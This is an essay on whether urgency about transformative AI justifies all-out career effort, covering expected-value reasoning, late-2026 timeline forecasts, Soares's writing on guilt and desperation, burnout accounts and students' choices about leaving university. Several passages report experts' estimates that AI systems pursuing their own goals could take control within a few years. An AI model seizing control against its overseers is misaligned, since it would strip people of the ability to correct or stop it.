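# Does urgency about transformative technology justify an all-out career effort?

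## What the question asks and what urgency has to show

An all-out effort means putting nearly all of one's working time and personal reserves into one goal, at the expense of others. People have made such efforts for wars, companies and medical degrees. The current debate starts from the belief that a transformative technology is close. Such a technology changes human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nuclear weapons are a historical case, and some of the physicists who built the first ones faced a form of the same question in the 1940s. Today the debate is mostly about advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

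Some people fear that companies will build AI systems much more capable than people, that those systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody will be able to stop them. The field of AI safety tries to prevent this, partly through technical research on getting AI systems to do what people want (alignment) and partly through policy and campaigning. In this field, a person's timelines are their probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive, and "short" timelines put it within a few years. Someone with short timelines may find it hard to justify a four-year degree, saving for a pension or taking a weekend off. So they ask whether to drop their other plans, work on the problem to their limit, and sacrifice their health, savings and friendships for it.

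### Four choices in one phrase

"Going all out" combines four decisions. Suppose a thirty-year-old hospital pharmacist has come to think that AI could kill most people alive. The pharmacist first has to decide whether to work on AI or on something else that matters, such as antibiotic resistance. The second decision is whether to start now or prepare first. Preparation builds career capital, the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective, but it takes time that someone who expects transformative AI soon may not think they have.

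The third choice is how many hours to work, and for how long. A sprint is an all-out effort meant to last a limited time. Some people would save their sprint for crunch time, the last months or years before transformative AI, when they expect work to matter most. The fourth choice is what to give up. Reserves are what a person can run down now but will need later: health, sleep, savings, friendships, free attention and general skills. Running them down too far can lead to burnout, which is lasting exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by prolonged work stress.

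These choices are easy to make separately. The pharmacist could take a job in AI policy next month and work forty hours a week, or stay in pharmacy and work eighty. Hours and reserves are the most closely linked, but an unpaid project at thirty-five hours a week can use up a person's savings, while a sixty-hour job among friends may use up little of their reserves, at least for a while.

An argument for one choice is therefore not yet an argument for the others, and some of the most urgent recent writing addresses only the first two. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic argues that most non-technical people in AI safety are therefore on the wrong projects, because their work is unlikely to pay off within six to twelve months.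 Instead, Jurkovic says, they should press the AI companies to slow down or pause, lobby California's government to make them do so, or lobby the federal government if a much more serious AI incident occurs. Following this advice could mean quitting a job, but the advice is about what to work on and by when, and someone could accept all of it and still work normal hours.

### The argument in premises

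To get from urgency to all-out effort, a person needs something like this:

1. The stakes are very high. Transformative AI could kill billions of people or permanently take the future out of human hands.
2. Time is short.
3. One person's effort can change the outcome.
4. More effort from that person changes it more.
5. The gain outweighs the cost to the person.

Therefore the person should put in everything they have.

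Most of the public argument is about the first two premises, which concern the world and are equally true or false for everybody. The other three depend on who is asking. Premise 3 depends on marginal contribution, the difference one more person or one more hour makes to the outcome. If an organisation would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the marginal contribution of the person it did hire is the difference between what the two would achieve, which may be small even when the job is important.

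Premise 3 can also hold for people who never change careers. Rob Wiblin works at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) says it is fantastic if a reader can switch to the problem full time, but grants that most people can't. He argues that the general public together could have an enormous effect, probably larger than that of the AI companies, because politicians fear public opinion. Each person's share of that effect is modest. If he is right, a few evenings of the pharmacist's effort are worth something, but we can infer very little from this about what a sixtieth hour in a week would add.

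Premise 4 is about that sixtieth hour, and people tend to pass over it because it seems obvious that more effort does more. "All-out" is a claim about the limit, so for the conclusion to follow, each additional hour and each additional sacrifice has to add more good than it takes away, until the person has nothing left to give. If that stops being true at fifty hours, premises 1 to 3 can all be correct and the argument supports a fifty-hour week. Premise 4 also needs to specify a period of time, because more effort this month may mean less next year, and then the question is which total is larger.

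Premise 5 has a similar complication. Losing sleep and friendships harms the person, and it also makes their work worse, which reduces the gain. Whether morality can demand the sacrifice, even when the gain is larger, is a separate dispute.

### Expected value, and what it leaves out

People who make the argument from urgency usually reason in expected value. To find the expected value of an action, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and someone's work lowers its probability by one in a billion. Then

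8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8,

so the work saves eight lives in expectation. If it lowers the probability by one in a million, the figure is 8,000. Nobody could ever observe a change that small, and no one could point to the 8,000 people. Still, on this way of reckoning they count just as much as 8,000 people pulled from a flood.

This result answers the common objection that one person cannot matter against a problem of this size. A very small reduction in a very large risk can do more good than most careers do. The result gives the pharmacist a strong reason to take the first of the four choices seriously. It also makes premise 5 look easy to accept, since few personal sacrifices seem large beside 8,000 lives.

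But the size of the shift was an assumption. Suppose that four years of 45-hour weeks would lower the risk by one in a million, saving 8,000 lives in expectation. If impact rises in proportion to hours, four years of 70-hour weeks would save about 12,400, or 4,400 more. If the extra 25 hours a week produce only tired work that somebody has to redo, they save nobody. And if the person burns out after one year at 70 hours and never returns, the total falls to about 3,100. The stakes are 8 billion lives in all three cases, so knowing the stakes isn't enough to determine which case applies. That takes evidence about how hours affect output, or about this particular person.

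The direction of the shift is also an assumption. The sign of impact is whether an action helps or harms on balance. Suppose a project has a probability *p* of lowering the risk by one in a million, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. Its expected value in lives is (2*p* − 1) × 8,000. That is 6,400 lives saved at *p* = 0.9, 1,600 at 0.6, and none at 0.5. At 0.4, it is an expected loss of 1,600 lives. High stakes and hard work both magnify errors as well as successes, so somebody at 0.4 who doubles their output also doubles the expected loss.

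Well-meant work could also plausibly do harm. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from earlier in 2026. If people predict that transformative AI will arrive in a particular year and it doesn't, others may stop taking them and the wider community trying to reduce the risk seriously. A campaigner who warns of AI in 2027 might therefore help if it arrives that year but do harm if it arrives in 2035.

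Holden Karnofsky had this difficulty in mind in 2021, at the end of a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history. *Call to Vigilance* closes the series without the usual call to action, because too many questions were open about which actions help and which harm. Karnofsky advised readers to take whatever steps are robustly good, and otherwise to get into a better position to act later. Karnofsky's forecast, a bit more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, left more room for patience than an expectation that it will arrive in 2027. But a shorter deadline doesn't show whether an action helps or harms, and it leaves less time to find out. Some people also argue that trying very hard distorts judgement, which would make harm more likely as the effort grows.

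### How short the time looks in late 2026

For premise 2, it matters which event the time is short until. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates several intervals that people tend to mix up, including the time until somebody builds a system with particular abilities, the time until that system changes the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things go. The point of no return matters most for a career, since work that takes effect afterwards comes too late. Ord picks a threshold for much the same reason. The Forethought essay loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

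The most striking recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They all now think this will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds that the first milestone would arrive before 2029.

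An assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, they inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in their most aggressive model.

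In the same week, Paul Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In the opening, reported by Wells in *Driverless* (2026), he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer for whom the lectures are named, admitted there that he had thought superintelligence was further off, and warned that nobody yet has a way to keep it under control (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

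A few days later Christiano told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went as fast as they could. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current trajectory. In Toronto he had added that much of the three-year risk comes after the first year, which matters for anyone planning an effort that would exhaust them by next summer.

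Not everyone has shortened their timelines this much. Tadepalli (2026) responds to the AI Futures update in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointing out that the METR findings are about automating AI research. They don't show whether an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything else, and people with longer timelines mostly dispute that step. Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused so much of the speed-up, since Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments at the same time. Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards shorter timelines is in the right direction, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

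Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has longer timelines and still held them at the end of November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over one feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that years of progress fit into months, without any more computing power. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Ord's essay had listed Erdil's median for remote work as 2045, so even his timeline seems to have shortened, if the two questions are the same.

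The longer forecasts have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is a good reason to lean towards the shorter dates, though it doesn't show that the newest and shortest ones are right.

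Premise 2 still holds as a claim about probability. Erdil's 10–20% would be alarming in any other field. But the AI Futures range leaves a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at nearly everything will *not* have arrived by the end of 2027, and Ord, writing before the METR findings, had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. People who accept the same odds can still aim at different dates because they disagree about leverage, meaning how much good a given person or sum of money can do if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Someone who gives the next three years a 15% chance should still aim their work there if they would have ten times the leverage in that case (0.15 × 10 = 1.5, against 0.85 for all the later dates together). With five times the leverage, they should aim at the later dates instead (0.15 × 5 = 0.75, against 0.85), and nobody has measured which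 multiple is closer to the truth.

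## Nate Soares and the case for desperate effort

Nate Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. He left Google in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group in Berkeley, and he is now its president. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares has also written at length about how to devote oneself fully to a problem of this size. He makes a better case for all-out effort than most, partly because he doesn't ask for longer hours. His case builds on two essays Yudkowsky wrote in 2008.

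### When the problem sets the standard

In the first essay, *Something to Protect*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people become very good at reasoning only once they need it for something they care about more than being good reasoners. He describes a choice between saving 400 people for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves more people on average (450), but the certain option is tempting because gambling with lives feels wrong. He then asks the reader to imagine that their daughter is one of the 500. Her chance of living is 80% under the certain option and 90% under the gamble, and a parent who works that out will probably stop caring how gambling feels.

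The same need should make people give up methods that don't work. Someone who takes pride in a method may keep defending it after it has failed, whereas a parent trying to save a child will drop it. The need should also overcome embarrassment. One commenter worried that other people would blame anyone who took the gamble and lost. Yudkowsky replied that such worries hold people back, and that a person won't act unless the motive is stronger than the worries.

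In the second essay, *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of effort. A desperate effort, an idea he takes from the Japanese word *isshoukenmei*, means trying as hard as one can, as if one's life were at stake. He says that anyone who can muster thirty seconds of willpower can lift more than usual this way. But trying harder won't lift a truck. That takes an extraordinary effort, which means leaving one's routine and doing things that one was never taught and that other people may not understand. Yudkowsky ranks extraordinary effort above desperate effort, and in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* he ranks both above the steady wish to improve.

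On this view, ordinary diligence falls short because people compare their effort with last year's, or with what an employer expects, and feel they have done their best. The effort required depends on the problem, however hard they tried. Yudkowsky had met people who said working on safe AI was futile because companies or armies would build the first systems for profit or as weapons, and who then shrugged. Others told him to get his degrees and publish ordinary papers first, which he thought would take at least ten years. He doubts that humanity can survive if everyone does everything "the ordinary, normal, default way".

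This is a good argument for trying something different, but a weak one for trying harder in the same way. If the truck weighs 2,000 kg and somebody who normally lifts 80 kg manages 100 in desperation, the extra 20 kg achieves nothing. It could matter if many people were lifting together and nobody knew exactly how heavy the truck was, because any 20 kg might be the last 20 they needed. That is arguably closer to the situation with AI. Still, Yudkowsky himself doubts that desperate effort achieves much on its own. He admires Japan for having a word for it, but points out that Japanese science isn't ahead of America's even though Japanese students study harder.

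Extraordinary effort is also more dangerous. Yudkowsky writes that a person who strains at a heavy weight may tear a muscle, but a creative idea that goes wrong could blow up the truck and any number of bystanders. When a boy once told him he wanted to change the rules of a game because ordinary rules bored him, Yudkowsky told him to break rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason.

Another problem is that desperation can make people abandon a failing method only if they can see that it is failing. The parent in the example will soon find out whether the daughter lived, but Yudkowsky said in the comments under the first essay that he didn't expect to learn whether he had finally succeeded or failed for probably at least another ten years.

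### Motivation without guilt

Soares wrote about how to live with a need like that in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of about forty short essays written over nearly a year. In the opening essay, *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015), which he posted under his forum name, he describes two kinds of people who are motivated by guilt. Some watch television for hours, feel terrible, and work intensely the next day because of it. Others feel guilty whenever they stop before they are exhausted, so they keep working until they are. Soares calls guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motive, and says it is especially common among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

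Soares calls guilt inefficient because, as Akash explains in *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, it works like a threat, which is most useful when nobody has to carry it out. The guilt people would feel about hurting a child works because they never hurt one. But if someone feels guilty about watching YouTube every night and keeps watching, the guilt isn't working. Soares would have this person look for what triggers the habit and experiment with changing it. If they meant to go to bed at midnight, they needed to act at 11:30, before starting the first video.

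He does keep one part of guilt, the jolt of realising he has done something wrong. He once came home two hours late without phoning his girlfriend, and when he saw how worried she was, he felt as if someone had punched him in the gut. He thinks that jolt was enough to learn from, and that days of regret would have added nothing.

Soares's next step is to drop obligations. Someone who thinks "I should read more" treats reading as what a good person would do and anything else as a failure, which makes it hard to weigh reading against other uses of the evening. Thinking "If I read more, I will know more" makes the comparison easier. *An unofficial Replacing Guilt tier list* quotes his rule that "Shoulds are for retrospectives, not for deliberation". People can say what they should do once they have worked out which option is best, but the word "should" can't help them work it out. He accepts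 that some people will give less to charity when they no longer feel obliged to, but he expects most to do more good, because they wanted to help all along and that wish lasts longer than guilt.

In Soares's approach, the wish to help replaces guilt. He asks readers to look at the suffering in the world without explaining it away, and to turn the pain they feel into resolve. Someone who works this way asks which available action is most likely to lead to a good future, and stops asking whether they have done enough to count as a good person.

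Soares is not asking people to work endless hours. On the series page for *Replacing Guilt*, he offers readers a way to build a better future "without falling apart in the process", and he wants them to feel worthwhile even if they stop work before they are exhausted. One of the essays is titled "Working yourself ragged is not a virtue". In Akash's summary, effort is a downside, and the aim is to get the most done over the long term rather than today. Soares rejects the idea of finishing everything and then resting, since there will always be more to do, and recommends a pace that people can keep up.

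### Desperation, recklessness and defiance

Near the end of the series, Soares describes three qualities he calls "dubious virtues". Truda and Soares (2021), in *Replacing Guilt*, an audiobook of the essays, explain that they are dubious because each easily becomes a vice if overdone or misused. Soares also reminds readers that for every person who needs a piece of advice, someone else needs the opposite.

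Desperation means fighting for something with everything one has. Soares warns against showing it towards people, which can strain relationships and leave a person in a bad social position, but he calls desperation towards a goal "vital". It is meant to stop people holding back. According to Akash, Soares asks readers whether there is anything they would give everything to protect if it were threatened. Those who find nothing should ask why they are holding back, and those who find something should ask whether anything they are already fighting for deserves "a bit of desperation", which is less than an all-out effort.

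Good recklessness means committing fully to the best path in view, even at poor odds, while being ready to leave it as soon as a better one appears. The bad kinds come from no longer caring, from anger, or from friends pushing each other into something dangerous to prove their commitment. It is easy to imagine the last kind in a small field of frightened people.

Soares learned to value recklessness as president of an undergraduate entrepreneurship club. Many who came for advice were naive enthusiasts who thought they were about to build the next Facebook. Others were competent programmers with decent ideas who knew the odds too well to commit themselves. He thought both groups would fail, and he recommends recklessness to the programmers. He says low odds are a fact about the path and needn't reduce the effort a person makes. He had long thought this way himself. In *On saving the world*,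 he recalls deciding when young to save the world, although he expected that he would probably struggle ineffectually for decades.

This seems inconsistent with his advice about pace. Soares says successful founders enter a state in which they work feverishly for fourteen hours a day, and he regrets that the careful programmers couldn't enter it. He sets no limit on how long anyone should stay in that state.

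Soares describes defiance as a reflexive refusal to put up with a broken world. He compares it to the reaction of a child who hates broccoli and has to eat it. He admires the child's inner decision not to be pushed around, rather than the rude chewing. He would aim the reflex at bad states of affairs, such as death, and usually not at people. A defiant person can still wait and choose the moment, because defiance settles only *whether* to struggle, not how. Settling that by reflex could save a lot of agonising. It could also be a mistake when it is unclear whether someone's work would help or harm, since a person who has already decided to fight may be slow to consider that they would do less harm by staying out.

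### Ten years without retirement savings

Soares has acted on his beliefs in his own finances. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years. When the podcast host Nicholas Thompson asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, Soares replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade".

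To see what such a bet costs if the world lasts, take somebody who would otherwise have saved $500 a month for ten years at 5% a year, compounded monthly. They would have

500 × ((1 + 0.05/12)^120 − 1) ÷ (0.05/12) ≈ $77,600,

of which $60,000 is their own payments and $17,600 is interest. They aren't $77,600 worse off overall, because they have had the $60,000 to spend in the meantime. But over another 25 years at the same rate, the $77,600 would have grown to about $270,000. To make that up, they would have to save about $450 a month for all 25 years, on top of whatever they were going to save anyway.

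At Soares's odds the bet is reasonable. A dollar saved at this rate becomes $1.65 in ten years. If the saver has only a 50% chance of being alive to spend it, that dollar is worth 82 cents on average, and saving breaks even at about a 61% chance of survival. However, someone who has stopped earning may get twice as much good from each dollar as they would now, and in that case saving is better even at 50%.

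Giving up saving is also a safer bet than it sounds. A person who turns out to be wrong can start saving again and can calculate in advance what the delay would cost, while health or a marriage may be much harder to recover. The bet also doesn't require any effort, since someone who thought catastrophe equally likely could stop saving and spend the money on holidays. Soares says he does everything he can to prevent the catastrophe and doesn't think it inevitable. On the podcast he alluded to C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living with the atomic bomb. Lewis wanted the bomb to find people playing tennis instead of cowering, while Soares would want it to find them lobbying for nonproliferation treaties.

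### Who it suits and who gets hurt

Intensity without guilt probably avoids some of the harms of intensity, such as days of self-reproach and the feeling of having no right to stop. But people get tired whatever their motive, as records of hours and output in First World War munition factories suggest, and they can run down their savings and friendships even while they are happy. Elias Schmied argues in *a simple argument for trying less hard* that trying hard makes people more prone to motivated reasoning, which could also happen to someone who feels no guilt. People who love the work may even be at greater risk, if they are slower to notice that they need a rest.

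Nicole Ross's *desperation hamster wheels* describes how her desperation to have an impact backfired in her first few jobs. She remembers sitting in a coffee shop one Saturday, worn out, forcing herself through each page of a book on biosafety and thinking she would be a failure if she didn't do this excellently. She considered only the roles her community praised most. She kept trying to do research, which she thought especially valuable, before she had the skills for it, and every mistake felt like a verdict on her. Her work got worse, the criticism made her more desperate, and she burned out.

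Under Yudkowsky's theory, desperation should instead have made Ross drop what wasn't working. Soares could reply that she was protecting the wrong thing. A parent wants the daughter to live, no matter who saves her. Ross had based her self-worth on her own impact, so giving up research would have felt like losing what she was desperate to keep. Her account fits this explanation well. But if every bad outcome is blamed on the wrong kind of desperation, no evidence could ever show that the advice is wrong.

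Ajeya Cotra objects to the other half of the theory, that guilt is a poor motive. In *The missing mood about EA guilt*, she says she works a fair bit more than forty hours a week out of moral obligation, and that guilt is clearly good for her productivity. She thinks that without it she would be in a much calmer line of work, such as "pilates mom". She grants that a certain kind of person hinders themselves by dwelling on their faults, but adds that everyone she has seen swear that guilt *only* gets in the way is a man.

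Her deeper objection is that this can't just be advice about motivation. Nobody tells a man who hits his children to drop his "shoulds". She argues that to talk people out of guilt about their careers, you have to show that doing as much good as possible isn't a real obligation, and she hasn't heard an effective altruist say so outright. Soares does tell people to drop their obligations, but largely because they will then get more done, and by her own account Cotra is a counterexample.

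Temperament seems to matter a good deal. Richard Ngo writes in *The virtue of determination* that none of the three dubious virtues fits neatly into his motivation. He relies on determination, which includes comradeship with other people who are trying. Some people have nothing to be desperate about, and one of them asked in the comments under *Something to Protect* whether this meant they were doomed. Yudkowsky said he couldn't answer from experience, because he had found his own cause without looking for it.

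We also hear mainly from people whose effort produced results. Soares writes that of the ten most competent people he has met, eight seem to have a habit he recommends, acting with confidence while knowing they may be wrong. That tells us little unless we know how common the habit is among people who got nowhere. If eight in ten of them have it too, the habit may make no difference. A commenter on *my model of ea burnout* points out that for every hero who visibly took on a major problem, many more are invisible because they never accomplished anything.

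A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 people try desperate effort, of whom 10 do outstanding work, 30 burn out and 60 notice no difference. If all ten who succeeded write about it but only three of those who burned out do, readers will find ten endorsements and three warnings, although burnout was three times as common as success. The bias can also run the other way, because people who would have thrived on more intensity but never tried it don't write about that. A commenter on *taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* thinks that "heroic responsibility", roughly the habit of treating a huge problem as one's own job, has a bad track record even without counting the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. This is an impression rather than a count, and the commenter often takes on the mindset themselves.

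The best clue to whether someone's desperation is useful is probably how they respond to other ways of helping. Suppose the pharmacist has spent three months of evenings on a course in technical AI research and is getting nowhere, and a friend suggests that they would do more good by writing to politicians. The suggestion will be welcome if the pharmacist is desperate about AI, but it will feel like an insult if they are desperate to be someone who matters. A person who is desperate about AI should also be relieved to hear that someone else has already solved the problem they were working on.

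Time off is another test. Ross had a concussion that kept her from working or looking at screens for a couple of months, and she discovered that her life still seemed valuable to her. Somebody who can't imagine a week off without feeling worthless should take that as a warning, however much they are getting done. Soares tells readers in a particularly fragile state to consider ignoring his essay on recklessness. People in that state may be the last to recognise it, so it helps to ask somebody close to them. Ross had a partner who loved her and cared about her impact only because he knew she wanted to have some, and someone like that seems a good person to ask.

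## A first-year student weighs starting now against studying

A degree takes three or four years and most of its benefits come afterwards, so a student who expects transformative AI before then may wonder whether to keep studying. In 2026, a university freshman tried to answer this question with arithmetic on a forum for effective altruists.

The freshman compares two plans. One, the sprint, is to study machine learning full time from now on and try to contribute to alignment as fast as possible. The other is to stay at university, build foundations and perhaps recruit other people to the field. The freshman scores each plan in made-up units of impact:

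| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Study first | 0 | 50 |

Starting an all-out effort now has little value even if transformative technology arrives soon, because a beginner has to compete with people who know more. It has even less value if the technology arrives in the medium term, since by then the student has used up their savings and has no deep knowledge to fall back on. Studying has no value if the technology arrives soon, because the student won't have time to benefit from it.

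If short and medium timelines are equally likely, the expected values are

sprint: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

study first: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

Studying also wins if short timelines are 80% likely, by 10 to 4.4. To find where the answer flips, let S be what the sprint gains over studying if timelines are short, and M what studying gains over the sprint if they are medium. With a probability *p* of short timelines, the sprint is better when *p* × S is larger than (1 − *p*) × M. The two plans are equal at

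*p\** = M / (M + S).

Here S is 5 − 0 = 5 and M is 50 − 2 = 48, so *p\** is 48/53, or about 91%. The freshman says that anyone who is 91% confident about something this uncertain should be concerned.

In this calculation, timelines are short if the world changes before studying pays off. For someone who enrolled in autumn 2026, that could mean any time before about 2031. Change by then is more likely than change before 2028, the date in some of the most alarming recent forecasts. A student who uses the probability for the wrong year will get the wrong answer even if every other number is right.

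### How much the answer depends on the numbers

The freshman says the numbers are invented and tells readers to try their own. Changing just two of them reverses the result:

| Assumptions | S | M | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the post | 5 | 48 | 91% |
| Studying yields 10 if timelines are medium | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| The same, and the sprint yields 20 if they are short | 20 | 8 | 29% |

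For someone who puts short timelines at 50%, the first two sets of numbers favor studying and the third favors starting now. None of the three is obviously less plausible than the others. The score of 50 has the largest effect, and it is a bold guess, because it makes the student who stayed 25 times as useful as the one who left. That might be true of someone who goes on to found a good research group, but it seems unlikely for the typical graduate.

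The formula is still useful because it shows what a student should try to find out. They probably can't improve on the experts' forecasts, but they can learn a lot about S by applying for jobs. If nobody offers them one, the sprint is probably worth less than 5. They can learn something about M by asking people a few years ahead what their degree has let them do.

### Doing some of both

The zero for studying is probably too low. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate writing in late 2025 describes doing AI safety research under graduate students, recruiting others and working part-time in the field while enrolled. The graduate avoided time-consuming courses unless they were obviously useful, like linear algebra, and designed a special major that freed hundreds of hours for safety work. The graduate now thinks this went a bit too far and regrets skipping more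 advanced statistics, which turned out to be necessary for the work.

If a student can get 3 units this way when timelines are short, S falls from 5 to 2 and the break-even probability rises to 96%. If they can get all 5, studying is better at any probability.

The 2 for the sprint is probably too low as well. People learn on the job, often faster than in lectures, and someone who starts now and turns out to have ten more years should achieve more than someone who has only two. If what they learn raises the 2 to 20, M is 30 and the break-even is 86%, which is not much of a change. But if studying is worth only 10 under medium timelines and the sprint is worth 12, M is negative and starting now is better whatever the timelines are.

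Few students face an all-or-nothing choice. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, written in the summer of 2026, a student who had finished a first year at university in Atlanta describes engagement with school as a scale. The student's engagement was about 65% in the first semester and 40% in the second, and the plan for the next semester was to take one class, or about 15%. The student therefore notes that staying in school would be very different from studying hard.

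This leaves the break-even where it was, at least if impact is proportional to time. Suppose a student spends 15% of their effort on classes and 85% on the sprint. On the freshman's numbers, they get 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 if timelines are short and 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 50 = 9.2 if they are medium. Compared with leaving altogether, they lose 0.75 in the first case and gain 7.2 in the second. Both stakes are smaller than before, but the break-even is still 7.2/7.95, or 91%.

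In practice, impact probably isn't proportional to time. The first few courses may teach most of what a student will use, and one class a semester may be enough to keep a place at the university. One commenter advised the Atlanta student to switch to an easier major, which might take 15 hours a week, and keep the degree as a fallback.

The calculation also assumes that nobody changes their mind. Many universities let students take a year off and come back. Suppose a student sprints for a year, returns if AI progress looks slower than they feared, and finds that the delay has reduced the value of studying from 50 to 45. The sprint then yields 5 if progress is fast and 45 if it is slow, while studying yields 0 or 50, so the break-even probability drops from 91% to 50%. If the student who stays can also leave when progress looks fast, and so get 3 of the 5 units, the break-even is 5/7, or 71%.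 More importantly, the wrong choice now loses at most 5 units, down from 48.

All this requires the student to notice in time which case they are in and to be free to act on it. The Harvard graduate, who came from abroad, would probably have left by the third year but needed the degree to stay in the United States. Leaving is much harder to undo for someone in that position.

A student could also shorten the degree. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks four years is too long for college (TechSpot, *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college*, 2026). Mukherjee's *College advice* cites Isaak Freeman, who finished a four-year programme in two, mostly by asking for exceptions and persisting after people refused. A student who did the same would graduate in 2028 instead of 2030, and if the shorter forecasts are right, the degree may be of use only if finished by the earlier date.

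### Students who left

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared she might not live to graduate. She told *Forbes* that she expects human extinction in a large majority of scenarios, given how companies are developing AI. She had also hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and doesn't plan to go back.

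Fear of dying before graduation gives a student a reason not to study but not, by itself, a reason to work on AI. In *less wronger numb89's Shortform*, a 19-year-old maths student in the EU describes reading *AI 2027* and considering leaving to learn a trade, or to travel and spend time with a partner for two or three years. One person replied that if civilisation is going to collapse that soon, skipping university is hardly an overreaction but doesn't gain much. They would base the decision on the futures in which a degree makes more difference. In the formula, this student's S is small because they have no plan for changing what happens if timelines are short, while Blair's is larger because she has a job that might change it.

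In 2025, Nikola Jurkovic made a different argument from Blair's, telling *Forbes* that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, every year at college shortens it by a year. Jurkovic then expected AI to match people's general abilities in perhaps four years and to automate the whole economy in five or six. On that timeline, someone starting a four-year degree would have a year or two to work after graduating. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told the same magazine that such AI was extremely unlikely within five years. Most forecasts have since moved toward Jurkovic's.

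Few students seem to have left for reasons like these. The Harvard graduate counts around ten in Boston who dropped out or took leave because of AI over three years, in a city where more than a hundred students are considering work on AI safety. In *Is College Dropout TikTok Telling the Truth About Gen Z?*, Wise (2026) looks at the viral videos of freshmen quitting and finds that their generation isn't dropping out more than earlier ones did. Changing direction is much more common. Stillman (2026) reports a survey on this in *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*, though most of those students are presumably worried about finding work, not about extinction.

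We know little about how the students who left have done. Blair found a job in the field. One person who answered the maths student had left a master's degree because of AI and didn't regret it, but advised the student not to do the same. They already had a bachelor's degree and hadn't left to improve their own life. They suggested taking a break or changing subject, and worried that students who left because of *AI 2027* and later regretted it would make the movement look like a cult. Nobody seems to have published what happened to the ten in Boston.

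The most enthusiastic report comes from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who said on a podcast in November 2026 that the best thing a promising student can do is drop out and join an AI company now. When the host pointed out that Brown hadn't dropped out, he replied that he had studied before the current boom. Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* adds that he has hired people who left university before finishing their final undergraduate year, and that they did exceptionally well. But OpenAI chose them from everyone who applied, and Brown doesn't meet the people it turned down. He also has an interest in recruiting, and a student who fears what these companies are building would first have to decide whether working for one helps or harms.

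Still, Brown is talking about students who can get a job. The Harvard graduate, who is much more worried about AI, gives similar advice. When friends asked whether to leave university, the graduate would reply, "Drop out to do what?" A full-time job in AI safety was a good answer, but learning alone while looking for one wasn't, because a student can do that at university, which is "a great waiting room" and leaves no gap on a CV. In *How do I plan my life*, someone answering a student due to graduate in 2028 also discourages almost everyone from leaving without an excellent alternative. They suspect AI will make degrees matter more to employers, since work tests may no longer show which applicants are better.

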